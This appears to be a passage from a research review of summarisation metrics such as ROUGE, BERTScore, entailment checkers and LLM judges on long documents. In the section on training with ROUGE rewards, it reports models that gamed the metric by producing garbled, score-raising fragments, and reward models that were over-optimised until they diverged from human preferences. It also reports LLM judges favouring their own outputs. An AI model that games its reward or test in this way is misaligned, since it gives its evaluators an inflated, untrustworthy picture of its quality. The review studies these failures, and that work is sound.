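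The study did not compute ROUGE, but SQuALITY gives a rough idea of how small these differences would be on it. In SQuALITY, a rise of 73 points out of 100 in coverage came with a rise of 6.4 points in ROUGE-1 and 1.9 in ROUGE-L. The five models scored 0.17 to 0.51 points below people on informativeness and faithfulness, on a five-point scale, so no two models were more than 0.34 points apart on either quality. If the same proportions held, a 0.34-point difference would correspond to about 0.7 points on ROUGE-1 and 0.2 on ROUGE-L. The standard error of an average ROUGE-1 score over 300 documents is about 0.5. The texts and writers are too different for an exact forecast, but sampling noise could easily hide a real difference in quality between two current models.

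ROUGE can't show the human advantage on a dataset with one reference per text, because the human summary is the reference and would score 100 against itself. The claim-based score has the same limitation. Testing for the advantage with either score requires a second human summary of each text, which the 120 new summaries would make possible on a small scale.

Some human references also contain information that is not in the source. The scientific dataset pairs research papers with news articles for the general public, which often add background. When the researchers checked claims only against the paper, 69% of the claims in the human summaries were supported, compared with an average of 74% for the models' summaries. The human score recovered once the check included evidence from the web. A model that keeps to the paper will miss this background and lose recall on both ROUGE and the claim-based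 score.

Finally, Liu and colleagues had each of the five models write an abstract of the paper reporting the study, and found eight errors across the five abstracts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the study used eight linguistic measures, when it used seven, and gave the wrong name for the statistic that measured agreement between annotators. The authors' own abstract mentions neither detail, so correcting both errors would not change ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L. The claim-based precision score would probably not change either, because the reference supports neither "seven measures" nor "eight".

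## What happens when systems are trained to raise ROUGE

Correlation studies compare ROUGE with human judgments of existing summaries. Training a summariser to raise its ROUGE score is a harder test of the metric, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. If high scores merely tend to accompany quality, training may produce summaries that score well without being good. In the early experiments that used ROUGE as the only reward, readers disliked the highest-scoring summaries.

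### How a score becomes a reward

In ordinary training, a model learns to predict each next word of a reference summary. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own summary, and a score called the reward determines whether that summary becomes more or less likely in future. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as the reward:

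1. The model writes two summaries of an article, one by always taking the most probable next word and one by drawing words at random according to their probabilities.
2. A program computes the ROUGE-L of both against the reference.
3. If the randomly drawn summary scores higher, the program makes its words more probable. If it scores lower, the program makes them less probable. The size of the change is proportional to the difference in score.
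4. The process repeats with other articles.

Every word of the drawn summary gets the same credit, including words that matched nothing.

A newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several summaries of the same text. With r as a summary's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Training makes summaries with a positive advantage more likely. Four summaries that score 30, 32, 34 and 36 have advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Scores of 30.0, 30.2, 30.4 and 30.6 would give the same advantages, so a lead of a fraction of a point can change the model as much as a lead of several points.

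Both methods depend on the ROUGE scores of single summaries, which are much less reliable than system averages. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings on 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, and people considered only 39% of the summaries with high ROUGE-1 scores to be good.

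### Higher scores, worse summaries

Paulus and colleagues trained three versions of a summariser on CNN/DailyMail. The first was trained in the standard way, the second started that way and was then trained only on the ROUGE-L reward, and the third was trained on a mixture of both objectives. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 on readability and on how well it captured the important parts of the article.

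| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.3 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.2 | 15.8 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 15.8 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

When Paulus and colleagues trained a model on ROUGE-L alone, the score rose by 3.6 points, but the summaries became much harder to read. For a story about the racing driver Jenson Button, the reward-only summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50.0, against 41.6 for the ordinary version, even though it contained fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Such fragments can still match words in the reference. When they used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

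The lower relevance rating is stronger evidence against ROUGE, because word overlap should track relevance. But the raters may have found it hard to give credit for the content of such garbled text.

Böhm and colleagues' experiment largely avoids that problem. Their summariser first picks sentences from the article and then rewrites them, and the reward affected only which sentences it picked. They compared the original ROUGE reward with one learned from human ratings, and limited the summaries from the learned-reward version to about the length of those from the ROUGE version.

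| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating (1–3) | Preferred, % of articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15 |
| Learned from human ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75 |

The ROUGE-trained version produced six summaries with redundant sentences, and the other version produced two. Only three people rated the summaries, which covered 20 articles, but the difference in ratings between the two versions was statistically significant. Koh and colleagues saw a related trade-off on long documents. Models given ROUGE-maximising passages covered more of the reference but often made more factual errors.

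### Selecting summaries by ROUGE

Reinforcement learning can go wrong for technical reasons unrelated to the reward, so *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also tested ROUGE without further training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, and a program kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. In other runs, the program kept the one that scored highest on a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two summaries people prefer. Human labellers then compared the selected summaries with summaries written by the original posters.

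As the number of candidate summaries grew, selection by ROUGE stopped improving the results sooner than selection by the reward models, and at a much lower level of human preference. Quality then declined as the number of candidates kept growing.

A weak correlation between ROUGE and quality would not by itself cause quality to decline. When labellers compared two summaries by the same ordinarily trained model, the one they preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 if scores and quality are normally distributed. On that assumption, picking the highest-scoring of 2,048 summaries should still raise quality by about 0.7 standard deviations, and picking from more summaries should never lower it. The decline therefore suggests that summaries with exceptionally high ROUGE scores have faults that ordinary high-scoring summaries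 do not.

The reward models had the same weakness, but it appeared after more training. When Stiennon and colleagues heavily optimised a summariser against an early reward model, its predicted preferences eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences.

More moderate training on human preferences worked well. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an ordinarily trained model ten times the size. Yet the preference-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the ordinary ones, and on pairs of summaries from the preference-trained models, ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage at the larger model size. The summaries were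 under 50 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how soon selection by ROUGE would fail on long ones.

### ROUGE as one of four rewards

Recent work on long documents uses ROUGE alongside other rewards. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMLDSum-LLM*, describe a summariser for documents with text and images, developed at the phone maker OPPO. Their 5,149 documents range from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference summaries in Chinese. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on such references, giving extra weight to keywords and to passages about images. They then applied GRPO with the reward

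0.5 × keyword coverage + 0.2 × match with the images + 0.15 × ROUGE + 0.15 × length control,

where ROUGE is the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

The finished model's ROUGE-L stayed between 36 and 40 at all document lengths, while GPT-5's was 37 on the shortest documents and 29 on the longest. GPT-5 scored higher on two other measures. For the first, GPT-4o read the source and rated each summary from 1 to 5. For the second, it split summaries into single claims to check how far each summary agreed with its reference. The table compares both models with a version of Qwen3-VL that had only ordinary fine-tuning.

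| Measure | Document length, tokens | Fine-tuned only | Finished model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 4,000 | 25 | 39 | 37 |
| ROUGE-L | 64,000 | 31 | 40 | 29 |
| Claims, F1 | 4,000 | 77 | 87 | 89 |
| Claims, F1 | 64,000 | 76 | 79 | 85 |
| GPT-4o's overall rating | 4,000 | 4.18 | 4.47 | 4.78 |
| GPT-4o's overall rating | 64,000 | 4.38 | 4.40 | 4.76 |

On the longest documents, the finished model leads GPT-5 by 11 points on ROUGE-L but trails it on both other measures. GPT-4o gave the scores on those two measures, and it might favour another OpenAI model. GPT-5 was the second judge. It did not rate its own summaries, but it gave the finished model 3.21 overall, below all five commercial models it rated.

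### Better content, imitation or exploitation

A higher ROUGE score after training could mean that the summaries have better content, that they imitate the references' style and length more closely, or that the model has learned to raise the score with text that shares more words with the references but reads worse.

Over all documents, GPT-5's summaries contained 90% of the references' claims and the finished model's contained 85%, so better content does not explain the finished model's ROUGE lead over GPT-5. If GPT-4o's checks are right, GPT-5 conveyed more of what the references say, but in words that matched them less.

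Content does explain part of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which covered only 73% of the claims. Zhang and colleagues argue that the gains are real because the ratings and claim scores, which were not used in training, rose together with ROUGE. This is a sensible check, and the model passes it on the shortest documents. On the longest, ROUGE-L rose by nine points, while GPT-4o's overall rating rose by only 0.02 and its completeness rating fell from 4.17 to 4.16. Most of that ROUGE gain must have come from changes that did not raise GPT-4o's ratings.

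The most likely explanation is imitation. The finished model had been trained on summaries written by Gemini, and the ROUGE reward pushed it further towards Gemini's wording, whereas GPT-5 had no such training. Imitation would also help explain why GPT-5's ROUGE-L fell by about a fifth between the shortest and longest documents while its claim score fell by only a twentieth. If the references get longer with the documents and GPT-5's summaries don't, the difference in length alone lowers F1. The study doesn't report summary lengths, so its data can't show how much of the effect comes from imitating style and how much from imitating length.

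Crude exploitation of ROUGE, like the fragments of 2017, is unlikely. The conciseness rating given by GPT-4o rose from 4.63 to 4.78 with the full training, and padded or broken text should have lowered it. These results can't distinguish imitation from a subtler habit, such as choosing common words that are likely to match the reference.

Scoring the same summaries against references by a different writer would show how much of the lead depends on Gemini's wording. Repeating the training without the ROUGE reward would show what that reward contributed. ROUGE scores might have risen without it, because half of the reward was for keywords, and a summary that names more of a document's key terms will usually match more of the reference's words.

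### Whether ROUGE helps alongside other rewards

Supporters of ROUGE rewards can reply that the worst failures came from using ROUGE alone. In the 2017 experiment, human raters scored the model that combined ordinary training with the ROUGE-L reward highest for both readability and relevance. It also had higher ROUGE scores than the model given ordinary training alone.

In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model to summarise sets of news articles (Multi-News) and to write a related-work paragraph from the abstracts of scientific papers (Multi-XScience). For the topic reward, a larger model lists the main topics of each source and of the summary, and a program measures how similar the lists are. GPT-4.1 chose between the topic-rewarded model's summaries and those of an ordinarily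 fine-tuned model for 100 examples per dataset, seeing each pair in both orders.

| Training | ROUGE-1, news | ROUGE-1, science | Wins against fine-tuning, news, % | Wins, science, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 43.2 | 33.6 | – | – |
| ROUGE reward | 41.4 | 35.2 | – | – |
| Topic reward | 39.6 | 30.5 | 60.5 | 86.5 |
| Topic and ROUGE rewards | 43.5 | 36.2 | 74.5 | 84.5 |

Adding ROUGE to the topic reward raised the win rate by 14 percentage points on news and made no clear difference on science. This moderately supports the reply. GPT-4.1 did not compare the two reward schemes directly, and people did not rate the summaries. All the reinforcement learning runs also used a length penalty. Without it, some early outputs were up to five times the target length.

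*Shaping Explanations* (2025), a paper on training models to write explanations, reports that adding ROUGE to a reward based on similarity of meaning slightly hurt results. It uses Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. The reward without ROUGE led to a rating 12.1 points higher, equivalent to winning about 52% of comparisons. ROUGE alone still beat the baseline by 40.3 points, or about 56% of comparisons, and did better than using a language model's judgments as the reward.

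Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained two small models to write long answers with ROUGE-L as the only reward. GPT-4's average rating of the answers fell from 3.59 to 3.37 out of 5 for the larger model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for the smaller one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers, some of them from Reddit, lowered the ratings further, to about 2.6 for both models, so the quality of the references was probably part of the problem.

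With better references, word overlap can be a useful reward. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models to follow instructions using BLEU, the translation metric that inspired ROUGE, as the reward. This training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a learned reward model. Human evaluators rated the two methods about equally.

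The researchers also tested BLEU on pairs of chatbot answers that users had already compared. With a single reference answer written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU gave the higher score to the answer users preferred more than 72% of the time. With a reference written by a very weak model, it did so 61% of the time, which was worse than always choosing the longer answer. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU with Claude's references. Combining BLEU with a reward model worked better than using either alone.

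These figures are much higher than the 57% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE, but the tests differ in difficulty. The chatbot answers in each pair usually came from two different models, one of which might be clearly stronger, while the 57% is for pairs of summaries by the same model. Reinforcement learning also compares a model's summaries only with each other.

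## Whether the replacements pass the same tests

The alternatives to ROUGE differ mainly in the text they compare a summary with. BERTScore and some claim-based scores use a reference summary, as ROUGE does. Entailment checks, question-answering checks and most LLM judges (language models prompted to grade summaries) use the source document. Several of these detect unsupported statements far better than ROUGE, but none has proved reliable on every kind of long document.

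### Comparing words by meaning

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. If the reference has vectors x₁ to xₘ and the candidate y₁ to yₙ, all scaled to length 1, then

- recall = (1 ÷ m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)
- precision = (1 ÷ n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

and the score is their F1. Each word counts by its similarity to the closest word in the other text, so "judo" earns partial credit against "self-defense". But "before" also earns credit against "after", because the two words occur in similar contexts. The default model reads only about 500 tokens, so the software cuts off the end of a summary as long as the average GovReport reference.

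In the 2022 ratings of arXiv and GovReport summaries, BERTScore correlated less strongly with relevance than ROUGE-1 did. Its agreement with ratings of factual consistency varies widely. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 on PubMed and −0.12 on SQuALITY, with 40 summaries each. Nguyen and colleagues report a tau of 0.52 with accuracy on arXiv and −0.46 on GovReport, though they probably compared the summaries with the source rather than a reference. BERTScore depends less on exact wording than ROUGE does, but with a single reference, a summary still scores lower if it covers different content.

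### Looking for support in the source

SummaC uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that one passage follows from another. Its simplest version compares each summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the highest probability, and averages these values across the summary. Nguyen and colleagues compared 14 metrics and found that a version of SummaC agreed best with the accuracy ratings on arXiv, with a tau of 0.70. On individual summaries, Wu and colleagues found that SummaC's correlation with faithfulness was 0.51 on PubMed but only 0.18 on SQuALITY. A summary sentence about a character's change of heart may rest on several scenes, with no single sentence of the story supporting it.

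Newer checkers, such as AlignScore and MiniCheck, can read longer passages. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran six checkers on long documents as follows:

1. Find the source sentences most similar to a given summary sentence.
2. Add the neighbouring sentences on each side to form short passages.
3. Score the summary sentence against each passage and keep the highest score.
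4. Average these scores over the whole summary.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the summaries in seven ways that should not affect their truth, such as paraphrasing, simplifying and turning statements into equivalent negations. A perfect checker would give the same score before and after. MiniCheck's scores changed little overall but were less stable on equivalent negations. AlignScore's scores fell sharply on court judgments when the summaries were paraphrased, negated or condensed. ROUGE would fail this test too, since most rewording removes matches. The researchers used an entailment model to confirm that the rewritten summaries were still true, but it may have missed real errors that caused some of the drops.

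The scores for the unaltered summaries are also revealing. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Checker | SQuALITY, one-sentence passages | SQuALITY, five sentences | Court judgments, one sentence | Court judgments, five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simplest version | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| AlignScore | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
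| UniEval | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

People wrote the SQuALITY summaries, and raters in the original study gave such summaries 94 out of 100 for correctness. Three of these four checkers nevertheless scored them as poorly supported. Uniformly low scores would not change how systems rank, but on the stories and the court judgments, Mujahid and colleagues found that broad statements, whose meaning overlaps with many parts of the source, tended to score lower than specific ones. A system that draws general conclusions could therefore score below one that lists details, even if both are accurate.

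### How often the checkers are right

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared faithfulness checkers with human judgments on eight datasets. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of faithful summaries a checker accepts and the percentage of unfaithful ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Summaries | GPT-4o with the whole source | MiniCheck |
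|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 40 | 80.1 | 84.8 |
| SQuALITY | 40 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| GovReport | 147 | 61.6 | 55.1 |
| arXiv | 146 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| DiverseSumm, sets of news articles | 377 | 57.4 | 49.3 |
| Average of all eight | – | 64.1 | 63.3 |

The best results come from the two smallest datasets. DiverseSumm, the only one with summaries by GPT-4, gave some of the worst.

A checker with 64% accuracy hides much of the difference between two systems. Suppose 40% of system A's summaries and 60% of system B's contain an error, and the checker is right 64% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful summaries. It flags 0.40 × 0.64 + 0.60 × 0.36 = 47% of A's summaries and 0.60 × 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.36 = 53% of B's. The 20-point difference shrinks to less than six points. With 300 summaries per system, the standard error of the measured difference is about four points, so the comparison could easily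 fail to detect a real difference.

Wan and colleagues also changed the order of the documents or sections in the source, which does not affect whether a summary is true. The largest change in GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 2.4 to 7.8 points across datasets. On average, accuracy changed most when the passages most similar to the summary were in the middle, which fits other evidence that models make least use of the middle of a long input. The evidence for this pattern is weak, though. On PubMed, all three new orders gave higher accuracy than the original, including the one with the key passages in the middle. Checking the summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score avoids the problem, and it lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy by only 0.8 points.

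*LongNovel* (2026) tests newer models on longer texts. It uses 600 summaries, half of them with errors, of novel passages that are 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Between the shortest and longest passages, balanced accuracy fell from 79% to 74% for GPT-5.2 and rose from 79% to 83% for DeepSeek-v4-flash. Both changes could be noise, since there are only 100 summaries at the longest length. MiniCheck fell from 50% to 31%, which is worse than guessing, probably because the benchmark counts unusable answers as wrong.

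These results suggest that recent models can check summaries of very long texts much better than chance. But language models inserted many of the errors on purpose, and a checker that finds those may miss the errors summarisers make themselves. The checkers also rejected some accurate summaries because of a change in wording or a missing minor detail, which is a milder form of ROUGE's problem with paraphrase.

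### Questions and claims

Question-answering checks test what a reader could learn from a summary. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check coverage and factual consistency this way. For coverage, the model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document and tries to answer them from the summary alone. For factual consistency, it writes 4 to 10 questions and answers based on the summary, then answers the same questions from the document.

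- coverage = questions the summary can answer ÷ all questions about the document
- consistency = average similarity of the paired answers, with any similarity of 0.6 or less counted as 0

If a summary says that an agency saved $4 million and the report says $2 million, the answers to "How much did the agency save?" will differ. A user can read the failed questions to see what is wrong with the summary, which a ROUGE score does not show.

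The table gives Kendall's tau with the 2022 ratings of 12 systems. For the consistency scores, the software compared answers by exact or partial match. The ROUGE-L figures come from the wider comparison of 14 metrics.

| Method | arXiv consistency | arXiv coverage | GovReport consistency | GovReport coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongSumEval, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
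| LongSumEval, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.33 | 0.42 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| QuestEval, an older question-based metric | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.55 |

LongSumEval improves clearly on QuestEval but not on ROUGE-L. The paper's introduction highlights a tau of 0.683 for consistency, but that figure comes from SummEval's news summaries. On GovReport, LongSumEval's tau is 0.03, which means it ranked 34 pairs of systems in the same order as the annotators and 32 in the opposite order. Part of the reason may be that ten questions cannot cover every statement in a 500-token summary. Three reviewers found that 92% of the questions asked for key information, but that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address.

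The results also vary with the number of questions. On arXiv, the tau for coverage was 0.67 with 3 to 6 questions, 0.39 with 9 to 15 and 0.58 with 12 to 18. Nothing about the method explains why tau would fall and then rise, so the variation is probably noise from ranking only 12 systems.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the failed questions as feedback for revising summaries. On arXiv, the average coverage score rose from 0.53 to 0.59 while the consistency score fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

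Claim-based scores check individual statements instead of asking questions. They measure coverage when the statements are compared with a reference, and GPT-4o agreed well with researchers on whether a summary of a novel contained a given fact. They measure factual consistency when the comparison is with the source, and their accuracy then depends on the checker. Cachola and colleagues added unrelated sentences to summaries in five steps. The claim-based score FActScore, with Llama 3.3 70B as the checker, fell at only three of the steps, while ROUGE-1 fell at all five.

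### Coherence in summaries of books

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured coherence by counting confusing sentences. They collected 100 books averaging 190,000 tokens, all published recently so that models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them in training. GPT-4 summarised each book in two ways. In hierarchical merging, it summarised sections separately and then combined the summaries. In incremental updating, it revised a single summary as it read through the book.

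Four annotators marked 1,193 confusing passages and wrote a question about each, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" The researchers sorted these into eight types of error, the most common being a person or thing that the summary mentions without explaining. GPT-4 then looks for the same errors one sentence at a time:

BooookScore = sentences without an error ÷ all sentences.

Annotators reviewing errors marked by others agreed with 79.7% of those marked by people and 78.2% of those marked by GPT-4. Scores based on the human and GPT-4 marks were also close, at 82.1 and 82.4 for incremental updating and 89.4 and 90.8 for hierarchical merging. The researchers did not test how many errors GPT-4 missed.

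With hierarchical merging, Claude 2 scored 91.1, GPT-4 89.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo 84.2, Mixtral 81.5 and a small LLaMA 2 model 72.4. These scores separate weak models from strong ones, but the two-point gap between Claude 2 and GPT-4 amounts to less than one sentence in a 40-sentence summary. Claude 2's summaries were a third shorter than GPT-4's. A summary that mentions fewer characters has fewer to explain, so leaving things out can raise the score.

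Readers did not simply prefer the more coherent summaries. When comparing GPT-4's two methods, they preferred hierarchical merging for structure by 59% to 35%, but incremental updating for detail by 83% to 11%. Overall, they favoured hierarchical merging by 54% to 44%, too small a difference to establish a preference with 100 pairs. BooookScore doesn't compare summaries with the book, so a clear summary of an invented plot would score well.

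### Language models as judges

The strongest evidence for LLM judges on long texts comes from *CourtPressGER* (2025), a dataset of German court decisions and their press releases. Automatic metrics gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B similar scores, while the LLM judge's scores were clearly higher for GPT-4o. Across ten set-ups, the judge's scores had a tau of 0.82 with human rankings, equivalent to putting 41 of 45 pairs in the same order. But the human evaluation was limited, and some of those pairs were probably easy to rank.

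Judges struggle with long inputs, so Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate summaries against an extract of sentences from the source. The correlation with faithfulness ratings rose from 0.51 with the full story to 0.85 with the best extract on SQuALITY, and from 0.64 to 0.76 on PubMed. Each figure rests on only 40 summaries, and the researchers again chose the best extract afterwards, so the true gains are probably smaller. Extracts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens generally worked best.

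Selecting sentences by their ROUGE overlap with the summary was the most dependable method. It works well for checking factual consistency because it finds the passages the summary draws on, but less well for checking coverage because it tends to leave out passages the summary ignored. That may help explain why GPT-4 still did worse than ROUGE-1 at judging relevance on GovReport.

Judges may also favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) measured how confident GPT-3.5 was that it had written a news summary and how confident it was that the summary was better than another. The correlation between the two (tau) was 0.41 on XSum and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail, and it rose to about 0.6 to 0.7 after fine-tuning. But not every model shows this bias. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude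 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other models did, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower.

Style can also raise a judge's marks. Cachola and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B lengthen or shorten human-written summaries without changing the content. Two judges, one of them the same Llama model, gave both the longer and the shorter versions higher average marks for coherence, fluency, informativeness and overall quality. Neither rewrite added information, so the higher marks for informativeness must come from the prose. Some of the increases were below 5%, but strong systems may differ by no more than that.

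In the same study, 20 people asked questions from their own work and chose between summaries of relevant research. No metric agreed with their choices much better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, ROUGE-2 scored 0.12 and the Llama judge's overall rating scored −0.10. The ROUGE-2 score is weak evidence about ordinary ROUGE, because the "reference" was a list of paper titles. Llama had written half of the summaries, and readers preferred DeepSeek's to Llama's in 73% of direct comparisons. A preference for its own summaries could therefore explain the judge's negative score, although the study did not test this.

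A judge's agreement with human raters also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared judges with the two groups who rated SummEval's 1,600 summaries, experts and crowd workers. One judge correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers. A judge 64 times as large did not close the gap, and the experts predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge did.

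Judges can also give different answers on different runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Llama 3.1's balanced accuracy at detecting inconsistent summaries averaged 59.1 on single runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1. A majority vote over three runs raised the accuracy to 61.4. Turning off random sampling removes most of the variation, but accuracy was then 58.4.

### What judges encode but do not report

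A judge may detect differences in quality that its scores don't reflect. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, examined two judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes before it writes its answer. They separated these activations into features and kept the few dozen that distinguished summaries experts had rated highly from those rated poorly. They then trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict the expert ratings from these features.

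The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 SummEval summaries, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance.

| Quality | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better in seven of eight cases, though the two gains on relevance are within noise. Part of the advantage comes from training, since the probes were trained on 1,280 expert ratings and the judges on none. When Haldar and colleagues fitted the judge's output to the same ratings, its agreement with them improved but still fell short of the probes'. The negative fluency scores may also reflect the instructions, which asked for text without formatting problems, while all the SummEval summaries were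 in lower case.

All of these summaries are of short news articles and come from systems older than today's language models. On long documents, a probe might recover an assessment that the judge model represents internally but does not output, though it could not recover a fact from the source that the model did not encode.

### What ROUGE is still good for

ROUGE costs almost nothing to run. In 2023, using GPT-4 to judge one arXiv summary against the full paper cost about $0.15, or $540 for 12 systems on 300 papers. Prices have since fallen, but ROUGE is still cheaper. It also always gives the same result with the same software and settings. Being cheap and repeatable makes it useful for checking whether a change to a system has broken something.

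A sudden drop in ROUGE is good evidence of collapsed output, as with the Mistral model that failed on the longest lawsuits. A normal score is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because repetitive text can still share words with the reference summary. Counting repeated phrases also helps. In the book summaries that Chang and colleagues generated by hierarchical merging, 36% of LLaMA 2's three-word sequences were repeats, compared with 9% or less for every other model.

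ROUGE also suits texts where exact terms matter, such as patents, although the evidence comes from very few systems. For formal reports with a trustworthy reference, ROUGE-1 remains a reasonable measure of shared content. ROUGE also works as a component of other methods, such as selecting source passages for GPT-4. In LongSumEval, it compared short answers more reliably than vector similarity did on most datasets.

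### Comparing two strong systems

No single score can settle which of two strong systems is better, so a defensible comparison reports each quality separately.

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary cover the important content? | Share of the reference's claims that it contains | Number and origin of the references |
| Does the source support each statement? | Claims checked against source passages | The checker's accuracy on a sample checked by hand |
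| Does the summary read as a connected text? | Readers' ratings, or a count of confusing sentences | Summary length |
| Which summary do readers prefer? | Blind comparisons by people who know the source | Who the readers were, and the share of ties |
| How closely does it match the reference's wording? | ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 | Software and settings |

Both systems should summarise the same documents under the same length limit. If only one was trained on the dataset's reference summaries, the evaluators should disclose that, because such training can raise ROUGE without improving the summaries. The LLM judge should come from a different developer than either system, and in pairwise comparisons it should judge each pair in both orders.

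Each difference also needs a confidence interval, which researchers can calculate by resampling the documents. Human comparisons need more pairs than most studies collect. If readers prefer one system 60% of the time, a study needs about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the study needs nearly 800. With fewer comparisons, researchers can still learn where the systems differ by having people read the summaries on which the automatic measures disagree most, but those documents are not a random sample, so the results cannot show which system is better overall.
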